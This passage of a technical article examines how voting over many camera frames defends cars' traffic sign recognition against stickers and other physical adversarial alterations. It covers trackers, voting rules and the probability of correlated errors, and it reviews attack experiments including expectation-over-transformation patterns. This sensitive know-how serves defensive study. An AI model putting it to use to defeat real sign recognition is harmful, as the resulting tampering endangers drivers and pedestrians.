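# Multi-frame temporal consistency as a defense against adversarial traffic signs

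## How a car combines many views of one sign into one reading

A car's traffic sign recognition system finds road signs in camera images and reports what they mean. Neural networks now do almost all of this work, and small, deliberate changes to an image can make them give a wrong answer. Signs are easy to tamper with, since anyone can put a sticker on one. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list stickers, reprinted sign faces, shadows and imitation raindrops among the alterations researchers have tried. They add that only the camera can read a sign, so a laser scanner cannot correct the mistake.

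A moving car records the same sign many times. Multi-frame temporal consistency is the requirement that many of these images agree before the car acts on a reading. The check takes little computation, and most driving software already contains some form of it. It seems that it should stop any alteration that works in only a few images, but its effectiveness depends on the steps between the camera and the car's final decision.

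### One approach to one stop sign

Suppose a car drives towards a stop sign at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) while its camera takes 20 still images, or frames, per second. The car moves 0.56 m between frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 m down to 4 m, where the stop line drops out of the camera's view. Over that distance, the car in our example records about 73 frames in 3.7 seconds. At 30 frames per second, it would record 110. The approach is the stretch of road from where the system can first detect the sign to where the car passes it.

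In each frame, a detector draws a box around anything that resembles a sign, and a classifier decides which sign it is. Some networks do both at once, while others keep the two steps separate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, Edge-TSR, which reads signs on small in-car computers. Its detector only locates signs, and a second network sorts each cropped region into one of 41 classes. The separation matters for attacks because a sign that the detector misses never reaches the classifier.

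The sign grows in the image according to the pinhole relation, which follows from similar triangles:

size in pixels = focal length × real size / distance

A sign's width in the image, in pixels, is the focal length in pixels times the sign's real width, divided by its distance, so halving the distance doubles the size. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a size as small as 10 × 10 pixels for a sign at 200 m. The same sign then measures 44 pixels across at 45 m, 100 at 20 m, 200 at 10 m and 500 at 4 m. Its image grows much faster as our car gets closer, by about 0.7 pixels per frame at 40 m and about 12 at 10 m.

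When a car approaches a sign at constant speed, most frames show the sign small and far away, so a vote that counts every frame equally depends mostly on those views. The frames are evenly spaced over distance, but not over the sign's size in the image. Wang and colleagues derive from the pinhole relation that the number of frames showing the sign at a given size falls with the square of that size. In our example, the sign is smaller than 100 pixels in about 60% of the frames. Only 15% come from the last 6 m, where it grows from 200 to 500 pixels. A car that brakes for the sign records more close views than this.

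Not all of those views contain a detection, even when nobody has touched the sign, and the number that do depends partly on the detector. With YOLOv5, a common fast detector, the same team detected an unaltered stop sign in no frames beyond 40 m, 25% of frames between 35 and 40 m, 52% between 30 and 35 m, 89% between 25 and 30 m, and practically all frames closer than that. The older YOLOv2 detected nothing beyond 20 m, which would leave our car fewer than 30 usable frames. Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate type, detected the sign over the whole range.

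### Linking the detections into a track

A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames and keeps a record of each object, called a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the usual design. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge et al., 2016) presents a minimal version of it, SORT, which the cycle below follows.

The cycle starts by predicting the position and size of each tracked box in the new frame. For each track, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, stores the box's centre, area and proportions, and the rates at which the centre and area change. The filter uses those rates to predict the new box before it uses the frame's detections.

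The tracker then calculates the overlap between each predicted box and each new detection, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An algorithm picks the set of pairs with the highest total overlap and rejects any pair whose overlap is below a minimum. Small signs are harder to match because the same prediction error reduces their overlap more. If a prediction is off by 5 pixels sideways, a box 40 pixels wide still has an overlap of 0.78, but a box 10 pixels wide has an overlap of only 0.33.

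For each matched pair, the filter corrects its prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a setting for measurement noise. The lower this setting, the closer K is to 1 and the more the estimate follows the detector rather than the prediction. If the filter predicts that the centre of the box is at pixel 812, the detector reports 820 and K is 0.75, the new estimate is 818. When no detection matches, the filter skips the correction and uses the prediction as the new estimate, so a track can continue through a frame in which the detector found nothing.

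Traffic signs fit this scheme badly. SORT assumes constant speed in the image, which Bewley and colleagues already considered a poor model for the pedestrians they tracked. The error is worse for a sign, because the pinhole relation makes both its position and its size change faster and faster. Lazar and colleagues measured the effect on difficult drives from Qualcomm's recordings. Their detector alone found 73% of the signs (its recall), and 66% of its detections were real signs (its precision). Adding the standard tracker BoostTrack++ raised precision to 72% but lowered recall to 69%, because the tracker removed some real signs along with brief false detections. With two filters that model acceleration and the change of acceleration, the team reached 74% recall at 71% precision. Requiring continuity loses some real signs even without an attacker, though better motion models can recover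 much of that loss.

Two thresholds determine when a tracker creates and deletes a track. The hit count, H, is the number of frames in which the tracker must detect an object before it creates a track, which filters out brief false detections. The reserved age, R, is the number of frames without a matching detection after which it deletes the track, so a track can survive brief misses. Wang and colleagues list the values for two open driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, and for a research recommendation that sets H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to 2 times the frame rate. The times and distances below are for our car at 25 mph and 20 frames per second.

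| Setting | H | R | Shortest wait for a track | Survival without a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.20 s, 2.2 m | 0.30 s, 3.4 m |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.15 s, 1.7 m | 0.25 s, 2.8 m |
| 0.2 and 2 × frame rate | 4 | 40 | 0.20 s, 2.2 m | 2.0 s, 22 m |

Zhu, Yang and colleagues made this recommendation in *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019). They chose the two multipliers that gave the best tracking score on the training videos of MOT16, a general tracking benchmark. The choice did not involve traffic signs, so there is no special reason to trust the figures here. Jia and colleagues convert the multipliers to 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second, and say that real deployments usually set both thresholds lower. NVIDIA's *DRIVE Labs* reports lower figures for its own surround-camera tracker, which takes about 90 milliseconds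 to start a track and 30 to 150 milliseconds to remove a false one.

The three settings in the table hardly differ in H, but they differ by a factor of eight in R. R determines how many frames in a row a tracked sign must go undetected before an attacker can make it disappear, which is 5 or 6 in one setting and 40 in another. A single matched detection restarts the count.

The confirmation delay is the time between the first detection of a sign and the moment enough frames agree for the system to act. H divided by the frame rate gives only the minimum delay. At the YOLOv5 detection rates above, four detections in a row become likely only within about 30 m of the sign, assuming misses are random. A car that first detects the sign at 38 m and completes four detections in a row at 28 m has waited 0.9 seconds, compared with the minimum of 0.2 seconds.

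### Five rules for choosing the output

The tracker groups the boxes that belong to one object but does not identify the object. SORT matches boxes by position and size alone, so a stop sign can stay in the same track even if the classifier labels it as a speed limit for a few frames. A separate rule has to combine the labels into one output. Papers use "voting" and "temporal consistency" loosely for at least five such rules.

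Label voting chooses the sign class assigned to most frames in a track, or in a recent window of it. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a model car that publishes a sign only if more than half of the last five classifications agree. The team used this rule because it had little training data and the labels flickered from frame to frame.

Confidence-weighted voting weights each frame's vote by the classifier's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, so one high-confidence frame can outweigh two low-confidence ones. This makes the combined reading more accurate when the classifier's errors are low-confidence, but less accurate when an attack produces high-confidence errors.

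A k-out-of-n rule accepts a result once at least k of the last n frames support it, and otherwise gives no result. The rule comes from radar, where *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses the common version, which requires three detections in four scans. The sequence hit, hit, miss, hit starts a track, but hit, miss, miss does not. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) applies the same logic in stages, with one threshold for accepting a track, a higher one for confirming it and a lower one for dropping it. For signs, k frames must report the same class. The strictest case is a hit count that requires unbroken detection, where k equals n.

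Label locking makes the output depend on earlier frames. In Edge-TSR, a label locks when it is the most frequent one among the last five classified frames, reaches a minimum count and has a high enough average confidence. The system then keeps outputting that label, even if single frames are classified differently, until another label reaches the minimum count and exceeds the locked label's average confidence by a set margin. Mishra and colleagues call their method confidence-weighted, but the vote counts all frames equally, and confidence affects only the lock. With this mechanism, accuracy on video rose from 64.75% to 75.33%, a result that applies to blur, glare and rain, not to attacks.

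Spatial memory keeps a detected sign stored until the car passes the sign's position, however long that takes. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary tracking, which typically drops an object within about three seconds, and reports indications of spatial memory in three of four production cars.

These rules can give very different readings of the same sign. In an invented example, a car approaches a real stop sign, and its classifier mistakes the sign for a speed limit of 45 for part of the approach.

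| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | stop | stop | stop | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | none | none | none |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – | – |

Suppose the tracker uses the Autoware.AI values, H = 3 and R = 5, and frames 11 and 12 are also blank. Both votes run over the whole track. The k-out-of-n rule requires the same label in three of the last four frames. The lock requires the same label in three of the last five classified frames, with an average confidence above 0.7, and a rival label must exceed that average by 0.1. The memory stores the first label assigned to three successive frames.

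| Rule | After frame 3 | After frame 7 | After frame 10 | After frame 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label voting | stop | 45 | 45 | no sign |
| Confidence-weighted voting | stop | stop | stop | no sign |
| 3 out of 4 | stop | 45 | no sign | no sign |
| Label locking | stop | stop | stop | no sign |
| Spatial memory | stop | stop | stop | stop |

After frame 10, label voting gives 45 by four votes to three, while the weighted vote gives stop by 2.7 to 2.4. The 3-out-of-4 rule has only one labelled frame left in its window and gives no reading. Two frames later, the tracker deletes the track along with every result that belonged to it, so only the spatial memory still holds a sign.

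Memory is not always the safest of the five methods. Suppose the seven labelled frames came in reverse order, with the four readings of 45 first. Neither vote would change its final result. The lock would also end on stop, because the early readings never reach the required confidence. But the memory would store 45 at frame 3 and, under the rule assumed here, keep it until the car had passed the sign.

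### What an attacker has to overcome

An attacker can pursue three goals. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. A misclassification attack makes it read one sign as another. In one example from Pavlitska and colleagues, the system reads a 100 km/h sign as a 40 km/h sign.

Different parts of the tracker counter different attacks. Label voting is the natural defense against misclassification, because the sign is still tracked and the labels compete for votes. It does little against hiding, because a frame without a detection casts no vote. A hiding attack must instead either prevent H detections in a row from the start or suppress detection in R successive frames later. An appearing attack needs only H agreeing frames, after which the tracker keeps the false sign until R successive frames pass without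 a detection. Spatial memory widens the difference between hiding and appearing attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a hiding attack must then succeed at every moment that could trigger the memory, whereas an appearing attack needs to succeed at just one.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses full access to the target model, including its weights, to compute the pattern. A transfer attack computes the pattern on another model and then tries it on the target, which is the realistic case for a production car whose software is secret. Either kind can also be adaptive, meaning that its designer knows the car votes over frames, or knows H and R, and optimises the pattern with that in mind.

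The defense relies on the idea that a pattern tuned to one view should fail in others. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that, because a camera has a fixed resolution, an altered sign may fool the detector at one distance but not at others, so "a simple rolling majority voting algorithm" over the frames should be enough. If the sign in our example is 0.75 m wide, the pinhole relation implies that a 2 cm stripe on it covers 13 pixels at 4 m but little more than one pixel at 45 m, where it blurs into its surroundings. A pattern that depends on such stripes is very unlikely to have the same effect at both distances.

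Combining views protects less against a pattern designed to work across many of them. With expectation over transformations, an attacker optimises a single pattern over many random changes of size, rotation and brightness at once. Another method, robust physical perturbations, adds real photographs from several distances and angles. Coarse patterns also work better at a distance than fine ones. Lu and colleagues themselves asked whether anyone could build a pattern that is adversarial under most viewing conditions.

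Agreement between frames offers no protection if an attack can produce the same wrong reading throughout the approach, because agreement measures whether readings are stable, not whether they are correct. Mishra and colleagues note that a system that outputs the same wrong label in every frame gets 100% on their own consistency score. The per-frame success rate, the share of single frames in which an attack has its intended effect, is also not enough to establish system-level success, which means that the attack changes what the car finally displays or does. An attack that succeeds in half the frames can lead to different outcomes under every rule that looks at runs or recent windows, depending on whether those frames are scattered evenly over the approach or form one unbroken block. Evidence of system-level success therefore has to show that the error lasts for most of the approach, not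 just that an altered sign can fool a network.

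## What probability theory says about voting over frames

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result about juries that also applies to frames. If jurors judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a majority is right more often than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. For label voting, the frames are the jurors. Suppose a classifier misreads a sign in a share e of frames, always with the same wrong label, and errors in different frames are independent. For an odd number of frames n, the formula that Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give for juries then becomes:

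chance that the majority is wrong = Σ C(n, i) × eⁱ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i frames fail, and the rest of the term is the probability that exactly those frames fail. With 11 frames, the vote is wrong if six or more fail. At a 30% error rate per frame, exactly six fail 5.7% of the time, seven 1.7% and eight 0.4%, for a total of 7.8%. The last row below uses the 73 frames that our example car records on its approach.

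| Frames in the vote | 30% error per frame | 45% error per frame | 70% error per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 43% | 78% |
| 11 | 8% | 37% | 92% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 32% | 97.4% |
| 73 | 0.02% | 20% | 99.98% |

The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wins most frames. At a 70% error rate per frame, adding frames makes the wrong reading more likely to win the vote, and a single random frame would be right more often than the vote. Near 50%, small changes in the error rate have a large effect on the outcome. According to Arrhenius and Markström, the slope of the majority's accuracy against per-frame accuracy there is about √(2n/π) for n frames, which is almost 7 for 73 frames. With that many frames, an attack that improves its per-frame success rate from 45% to 55% raises its chance of winning the vote from 20% to 80%.

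*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting is at least as accurate as any other way of combining labels when there are two possible labels, both equally likely beforehand, and errors are independent and equally likely in every frame. With dozens of sign classes, natural errors also tend to scatter over several wrong labels, which splits the vote against the correct one. A misclassification attack with one target label does not split its votes this way.

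Real frames are not equally reliable, because the sign is small in some and large in others. Arrhenius and Markström report that the theorem requires only that the average accuracy exceed one half, and that for a given average, voters of unequal accuracy do at least as well as equally accurate ones. In an extreme case with 11 frames, a sticker always works in three, works 30% of the time in a fourth and never works in the other seven. The average error is again 30%, but the vote is always right. A vote over only the most recent frames does not get this benefit. If a sticker works in 90% of the frames within some range of distances, a five-frame vote in that range is wrong 99% of the time, even if the sticker fails everywhere else.

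### A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality

Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) worked out how many frames are enough for a vote to be more accurate than a single frame in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*. The vote is over the outputs of a tampering detector that labels each frame "adversarial" or "clean", but the same mathematics applies to sign labels. They also tried the detector on videos of altered signs.

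Let p be the chance that one frame is right and Y the number of correct frames among L. On average Y is pL. The majority can only be wrong if Y falls to L/2 or below, which is L(2p − 1)/2 less than its average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of L independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its average by t or more:

P(|Y − pL| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/L)

Putting t = L(2p − 1)/2 into it gives a limit on the vote's error of 2 exp(−L(2p − 1)²/2). The vote beats a single frame if this limit is below 1 − p, the error of one frame. Taking logarithms and solving for L gives the published condition:

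L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

According to the caption of the paper's graph, this means more than 40.24 frames for p = 0.6 and more than 4.69 for p = 0.9. Recomputing the formula gives 80.47 and 9.36. The printed values are about half of these, probably because the calculation left out the formula's leading factor of 2.

The mistake makes no practical difference, because even the smaller numbers are far more frames than are needed when errors are independent. Three frames are enough for any p between 0.5 and 1, since a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 64.8% for p = 0.6 and 97.2% for p = 0.9. The inequality is very loose. For 81 frames at p = 0.6, it limits the vote's error to 39.6%, while the exact binomial value is 3.4%. For 11 frames at p = 0.9, the limit is 5.9% and the exact value is 0.03%. The inequality is loose partly because it counts deviations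 in both directions, although only a shortfall of correct frames can make the vote wrong. Counting one direction removes the ln 2 and lowers the requirement to 45.8 frames for p = 0.6 and 7.2 for p = 0.9.

### One sticker appears in every frame

Of the conditions Kaur and colleagues list for their result, independence is the one a sticker is most likely to break. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) illustrate independent and dependent errors with an oncoming car whose position the system misjudges. If rain causes the errors, an engineer can treat them as independent because the drops fall differently in each frame, but if the car's reflective surface causes them, the same problem recurs in every frame. A sticker is also part of the object's surface, so the errors it produces share a cause.

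Trackers usually ignore correlation between misses in successive frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that a tracker has followed for some time and then misses in three successive time steps. Before the misses, the tracker put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If it assumes that misses are independent and happen 5% of the time, three in a row lower that probability to 11%. If it allows for failures that persist for a while, the same three misses lower it only to 87.5%.

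Errors are strongly dependent across frames even when nobody has attacked the sign. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used image series of German signs recorded as a car drove towards them. They added realistic rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the sign and other defects, most of which stayed constant through a series. Their classifier misread 7.89% of the images, and a majority vote after ten frames was still wrong in 3.69% of cases. If the errors had been independent at the average rate, the vote would have been wrong in at most 0.06% of cases, so the actual error rate was more than 60 times higher. Voting did reduce errors, but part of the improvement came from the sign getting larger as the car approached.

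The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent frames whose average would be as steady as that of the n correlated ones:

effective frames = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two frames, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With 30% error and ρ = 0.5, the chance that one frame is wrong rises from 30% to 65% once another frame is known to be wrong. Thirty such frames are equivalent to 30/15.5, or 1.9, independent frames. Our car's 73 frames are equivalent to 1.97, and the 110 frames of a faster camera to 1.98. The equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so a higher frame rate adds practically nothing.

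*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a majority vote, using nine language models voting on questions about short texts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent voters. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap. The value of ρ for a camera can't be inferred from language models reading text, but the result does suggest that confidence-weighted voting cannot make up for errors that the frames share.

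### Majority votes with correlated voters

Several theorems extend Condorcet's result to dependent voters. One common approach adds an "opinion leader", an outside influence that acts on all voters at once, much as a sticker can affect every frame. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into ordinary correlation coefficients, so results proved in one form carry over to the other.

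A bound by Krishna Ladha from 1992, which Arrhenius and Markström restate, needs only the average accuracy and the pairwise correlations. If every frame is right with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the majority is right with probability of at least

d² / (σ² + d²), where d = n(p − ½) and σ² = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If errors are independent, this bound guarantees that a vote over 30 frames, each right 70% of the time, is right at least 85% of the time. The exact value is about 98%. At ρ = 0.5 the guarantee drops to 27%, and it stays below 28% however many frames the car adds, which is worse than the 70% accuracy of a single frame. The vote may well be much more accurate than the bound, but knowing the correlation alone is not enough to show that.

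The reason is that ρ does not determine how the errors are distributed. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of this field, credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing that the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. The review also describes the use of de Finetti's theorem. If the order of the frames does not matter, the theorem lets us treat each approach to the sign as having its own error rate, fixed by the light, the weather and the sticker, with frames erring independently within that approach. With many frames, the vote fails in exactly those approaches whose error rate is above one half.

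In the invented cases below, the error averaged over all frames is always 30%.

| How the errors fall across approaches | ρ | Vote over 11 frames wrong | Vote over very many frames wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% error in every approach | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| 15% of approaches all wrong, 35% all right, 50% with 30% error | 0.5 | 19% | 15% |
| 46% of approaches with 65% error, 54% with none | 0.5 | 39% | 46% |
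| 30% of approaches all wrong, 70% all right | 1 | 30% | 30% |

Every row is compatible with a per-frame success rate of 30%. The two middle cases have the same per-frame error, correlation and effective sample size, yet voting halves the error in one and raises it by half in the other. In the last case, voting has no effect because the frames within each approach always agree, and no rule based only on the labels can identify the bad approaches.

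Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the remaining error for a smoother kind of dependence, in which each voter's judgement is the sum of a shared random component and a private one. As the number of voters grows, the error of the majority falls only to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the underlying judgements. For p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, infinitely many frames would still leave an error of 23%, compared with 30% for one. The underlying correlation r is larger than the correlation of the resulting errors, which is about 0.32 in this case, so the two cannot stand in for each other.

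Dependence between frames can also help. Arrhenius and Markström point out that negative correlations make a majority vote more accurate. A pattern that fools the classifier from a distance only when it fails up close would have this effect. A sticker that works or fails in all frames depending on the day's light has the opposite effect.

### How long a run of misses an attack needs

If a tracker counts successive frames, a hiding attack must succeed in R frames in a row to delete the track. If frames are independent, the chance of this happening in a given block of R frames is the per-frame success rate raised to the power R. The table includes the settings of the driving systems described earlier and a tracker from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row.

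| R | 70% success per frame | 90% | 98% | Rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Autoware.AI) | 17% | 59% | 90% | 87.1% |
| 6 (Baidu Apollo) | 12% | 53% | 89% | 89.1% |
| 9 | 4% | 39% | 83% | 92.6% |
| 40 (2 × frame rate, at 20 per second) | under 0.01% | 1.5% | 45% | 98.3% |
| 60 (2 × frame rate, at 30 per second) | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 30% | 98.9% |

Jia and colleagues use the last setting to argue that an attack on detection alone needs a per-frame success rate of over 98%, which no attack had reached by 2019. They get this figure from 59/60, or 98.3%. It is a rough guide, not a threshold, because an attack that succeeds on 98% of frames still deletes the track in 30% of 60-frame blocks. To delete it in 95% of blocks, an attack must succeed on 99.9% of frames.

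The misses can also fall in more than one block of frames. On an approach of 110 frames, a run of 60 misses can begin at the first frame, or at any of the next 50 if a detection comes just before it. The chance of at least one such run is therefore 0.98⁶⁰ × (1 + 50 × 0.02), or about 60%. Some of these runs would end too late to matter, and after others the tracker might find the sign again.

More importantly, the 98% figure applies only to a sign that already has a track. It is far easier to stop a track from forming, because that only requires preventing H detections in a row. With H = 6 and 110 frames, an attack that hides the sign in each frame independently with probability 70% prevents a track in 95% of approaches. At a probability of 50%, it still does so in 42%. Lower values of H protect real signs better. Over our car's 73 frames, the 70% attack prevents a track in 66% of approaches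 with H = 4 and in 24% with H = 3.

For appearing attacks the effect is reversed, because more frames mean more chances for a false sign to be confirmed. A projected sign that the detector accepts in 30% of frames has only a 0.8% chance of being detected in four given consecutive frames, but over a 73-frame approach the chance of at least one such run is 34%. If only three consecutive detections are required (H = 3), it rises to 76%.

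Correlation changes these results more than it changes a majority vote. An attack that hides the sign in the first 60 of 110 frames and fails in the rest has a per-frame success rate of 55% and always produces a run of 60 misses. Independent misses at the same rate would almost never produce one. Clustered detections likewise help a tracker to complete H. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated driving behind another vehicle and found that the length of the intervals without detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. If those intervals were short, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

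### Choosing k

In a k-out-of-n rule, a higher k rejects more false signs but also misses more real ones. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR for Ocean Ship Detection*, a 2025 study of radar satellites, gives a simple example. A detector that finds a ship in 36.9% of single looks finds it 99% of the time if one hit in ten looks is enough, but this rule also increases false alarms. If a single look produced a false alarm 5% of the time, ten looks would produce at least one 40% of the time.

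Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies such a rule to an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs beside the runway. The system confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of 12 images. To meet its safety target, it must miss a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. If misses are independent and equally likely in every image, the binomial formula allows a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which gives about 0.5 failures in 10,000 operations. But if a sticker or a patch of fog hid one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, the failure rate would be five times the target, whatever the value of k.

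The next table is also calculated for 12 images, but on the assumption that an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding in each frame, independently of the other frames. The attack either makes a false sign appear or hides a real one.

| Frames required, out of 12 | System confirms the false sign | System fails to confirm the real sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 12% | 4% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 51% |
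| 12 | under 0.001% | 99% |

A setting of 6 looks like a reasonable compromise, but the figures are for a single window. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* describes a radar rule that restarts the count after a failed attempt. A car that used this rule would have several chances to confirm a sign during one approach, so a longer approach would make it more likely to confirm both false and real signs.

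Which error is worse depends on the sign. A false stop sign on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, while a missed one at a junction may cause a side-on crash. Li and Hai prove that the best k rises or stays the same as false acceptances become more harmful. They also tested ways of choosing k on 28 language models that had to approve or reject answers. Choosing k by the harm of each error, while assuming independent votes, produced 82% of the total improvement over a simple majority. Including the measured correlations produced the other 18%. Choosing k this way is therefore worthwhile even when the correlation is uncertain, at least for voters like those models.

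When errors are strongly correlated across frames, the choice of voting rule makes little difference. If the attacks in the table fooled the classifier in all 12 frames on 30% of approaches and in no frames on the rest, both columns would show 30% in every row. Li and Hai prove more generally that any fixed k-out-of-n rule behaves like a single voter as correlation approaches 1. They also show that unanimity can be weaker evidence than it appears if voters are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. This could happen with traffic signs if a printed false sign gives steady readings while a real sign's label flickers at a distance.

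These formulas do not give ρ for a particular sticker, camera and road, or show how the sticker's successes are distributed over approaches. Only repeated drives can measure these, and the number of drives matters more than the number of frames. Ten approaches with 73 frames each yield 730 images, but at ρ = 0.5 within each approach they carry about as much information as 20 independent images. If the vote was correct in all ten approaches, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

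## Photographs and drive-by recordings of altered signs

Researchers record altered signs by taking separate photographs from a few chosen positions or by filming the sign from a moving car. A photograph shows whether an alteration works at one distance and angle. Video also shows the order of the misread frames, which matters for trackers and for defenses that combine votes from recent frames.

### The experiment behind the simple vote

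The claim that a rolling majority vote would be enough goes back to an experiment that Lu and colleagues ran in 2017, mostly with photographs. They took 180 photos of stop signs from a car and used 100 of them to attack a version of YOLO that had learned to find stop signs from a general image collection. For each photo, they cropped the sign and computed three altered versions, each with a different method. The fast sign method changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The iterative method takes 20 smaller steps of this kind. L-BFGS searches for a small change that causes an error. The team also used another 30 photos to compute patterns on a separate sign classifier and, according to the caption of their results, tested these on YOLO too.

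They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed each print from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that fail once the sign is printed and photographed.

| Pattern | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 clean prints) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
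| Fast sign, computed on the detector | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative, computed on the detector | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS, computed on the detector | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| None (30 clean prints) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Fast sign, computed on the classifier | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative, computed on the classifier | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS, computed on the classifier | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

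The iterative attack on the detector fits the argument best. It cut detection from 65% to 29% at 0.5 m and made almost no difference at 1.5 m. The destruction rates match a count limited to signs that YOLO detected in their clean printed form at the same distance. Of those signs, YOLO still detected 21 of 65 after alteration at 0.5 m, and 24 of 28 at 1.5 m.

However, YOLO missed 72% of even the clean prints at 1.5 m, so a majority vote over such photos would have missed an untouched sign too. Both distances are also very short. A 0.75 m sign looks as wide as a 21 cm A4 sheet when it is 3.6 times as far away, so the photos correspond to a real sign at about 1.8 m and 5.4 m. Our example car records only two or three of its 73 frames from closer than 5.4 m.

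One result in the table shows the opposite trend. The fast sign pattern computed on the classifier was much stronger at the longer distance, where YOLO found only 2 of the 30 altered signs (7%), compared with 9 clean ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser structure of these patterns, which a camera can still resolve from further away. They therefore believe that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

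The team also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, recording two frames per second. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in all the others. The team attributed this to low resolution and ordinary detector error. At our car's speed, such a camera takes a frame every 5.6 m, or about eight over the whole approach. That is too few to rule out an error long enough to create a track in the open driving systems described earlier, which need three or four frames. If the two wrong frames were consecutive, the error may have lasted half a second, which a camera with 20 frames per second would record as about ten wrong frames.

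All three methods fitted the pattern to a single image. The experiment is good evidence that patterns made for one view tend to fail in others, but it did not test patterns made for many views.

### Computing one pattern for many views

An attacker cannot repaint a sign for every frame, so *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020) looks for one "universal" pattern for all photos of a sign, whatever the distance, angle or light.

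The standard way to find such a pattern is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. An ordinary attack on an image x looks for the change δ that minimises the loss in one view:

L(f(x + δ), target)

Here f is the network, and the loss L is small when the network outputs the label that the attacker wants. Expectation over transformation minimises the average loss over many views instead:

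average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), target)

Each t is a random transformation that resizes, rotates, brightens or darkens the altered image, or adds noise to it. At each step, the program draws a new batch of transformations, calculates the loss for each and adjusts δ to lower the average loss. A limit or penalty on δ keeps the change small.

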